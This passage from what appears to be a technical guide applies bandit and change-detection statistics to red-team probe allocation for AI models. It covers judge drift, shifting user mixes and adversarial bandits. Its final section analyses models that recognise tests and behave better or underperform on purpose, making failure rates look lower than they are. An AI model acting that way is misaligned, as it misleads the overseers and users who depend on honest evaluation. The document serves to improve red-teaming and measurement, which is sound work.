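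With a threshold of ln 10,000, or about 9.2, false alarms average at most about one per 10,000 probes. The average delay in detecting a real change is roughly the threshold divided by KL(θ₁, θ₀), the divergence that also appears in the Lai–Robbins limit. The table gives the approximate delay when a category's hit rate doubles.

| Category | Change in hit rate | Probes before an alarm | Their cost |
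|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 to 0.20 | 210 | 210 |
| B | 0.02 to 0.04 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| C | 0.005 to 0.01 | 4,700 | 9,400 |
| D | 0.0005 to 0.001 | 48,000 | 480,000 |

Detection is therefore practical for A and perhaps B, but not for a doubling of D's rate. A detector looking for a much bigger jump in D, to a rate of 0.05, would need only about 60 probes, but a rule that has stopped choosing D will not supply them. As Qi and colleagues note, some detection methods also require the team to know the smallest change worth detecting. The regret of these methods grows at about the same rate as that of discounting and sliding windows.

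An alarm does not show what changed. The judge may have started to miss more failures or flag more safe outputs. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AISI describes revising its automated monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It treats its measured cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor can still miss cases. A team that revises its judge should run the new version over stored outputs so that it does not mistake a change in the judge for a change in the model.

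### New users

When only the mix of users changes, the old results are still correct for the kinds of input that produced them. Forgetting them would waste evidence. The team can instead keep a separate hit rate for each group of inputs and weight it by that group's current share of the traffic. With shares q₁, q₂ and so on, the failure rate in use is

q₁θ₁ + q₂θ₂ + …

Suppose the hit rate in C is 0.003 on inputs like those written by adults and 0.023 on inputs like those written by teenagers. The overall rate is 0.005 if teenagers write 10% of the inputs, and it rises to 0.011 if their share grows to 40%. The team can calculate this change without new probes if it recorded results for each group separately and can estimate the groups' shares. As of December 2026, no published measurement had been found of how a changing mix of ordinary users affects hit rates.

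Reweighting fails when users send a kind of input the team has never tested. The team then needs a new category or subcategory, with its own prior and early probes. The same is true when customers start running agents in groups.

### Attackers and adversarial bandits

Adversarial bandit methods do not assume that rewards follow a stable pattern. An opponent may set the rewards to be as unhelpful as possible, so the player has to keep choosing partly at random. EXP3.S, a rule designed for this setting, gives each arm a weight. It usually picks arms in proportion to their weights, but makes a fixed share of its choices uniformly at random. A reward raises the chosen arm's weight by more if that arm was unlikely to be picked. Every arm also gains a little weight each round so that a neglected one can recover.

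For K arms and Υ changes of the best arm, Garivier and Moulines give the regret bound of a well-tuned EXP3.S as

2√(e − 1) × √(K T (Υ ln(KT) + e)).

With four categories, 10,000 probes and one change, the regret bound for EXP3.S is about 1,900 hits, nearly twice as many as probing category A throughout would produce. The recommended tuning chooses about 5.6% of probes at random, or about 140 per category, which is much like guaranteeing each category a minimum number of probes. In both simulations by Garivier and Moulines, the discounted and sliding-window rules had lower regret than EXP3.S.

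An adversarial bandit is also an imperfect model of red-teaming. Attackers adapt to the model's defences, but they usually cannot see how the red team divides its probes. Developers do respond to that division, because they repair what the team finds. Regret is usually defined by comparing the team's hits with the hits another choice would have produced at the same hit rates. This does not account for the different repairs developers would have made if the team had tested something else.

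The more useful response to adaptive attackers is to update the probes. If the company's monitoring staff find a new kind of attack, the team can add it to its probe generation and start a new record for the affected categories. The old results still describe how the model handles the old attacks. Random exploration can reveal that a category has become worse under the existing probes, but it will not generate the new attack.

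### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Suppose a model recognises a share r of the probes and never fails on those. If its hit rate on the rest is θ, the measured rate is

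(1 − r)θ.

If an update raises r from 0.2 to 0.8, the measured rate in C falls from 0.004 to 0.001, although the model fails real users as often as before. The result looks like a successful repair, so Thompson sampling moves probes elsewhere. Discounting makes this happen sooner because it discards the older results, which were closer to the true rate.

Recognition can also distort the comparison between categories. An agent may spot an artificial mailbox more easily than an invented conversation about self-harm. The rule would then send more probes to categories with realistic tests, even if the model is more dangerous in others. Discounting, windows and random exploration don't correct this, because every probe in the affected category has the same bias.

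A developer can look for the bias by replaying real users' inputs, with their permission, alongside invented ones on the same topics. If the failure rate falls on invented inputs after an update but not on real ones, the team should rebuild its probes before trusting the lower rate. In D this comparison would need far more hits than the team is likely to get, so the team would have to rely on more realistic tests and on monitoring of actual use.
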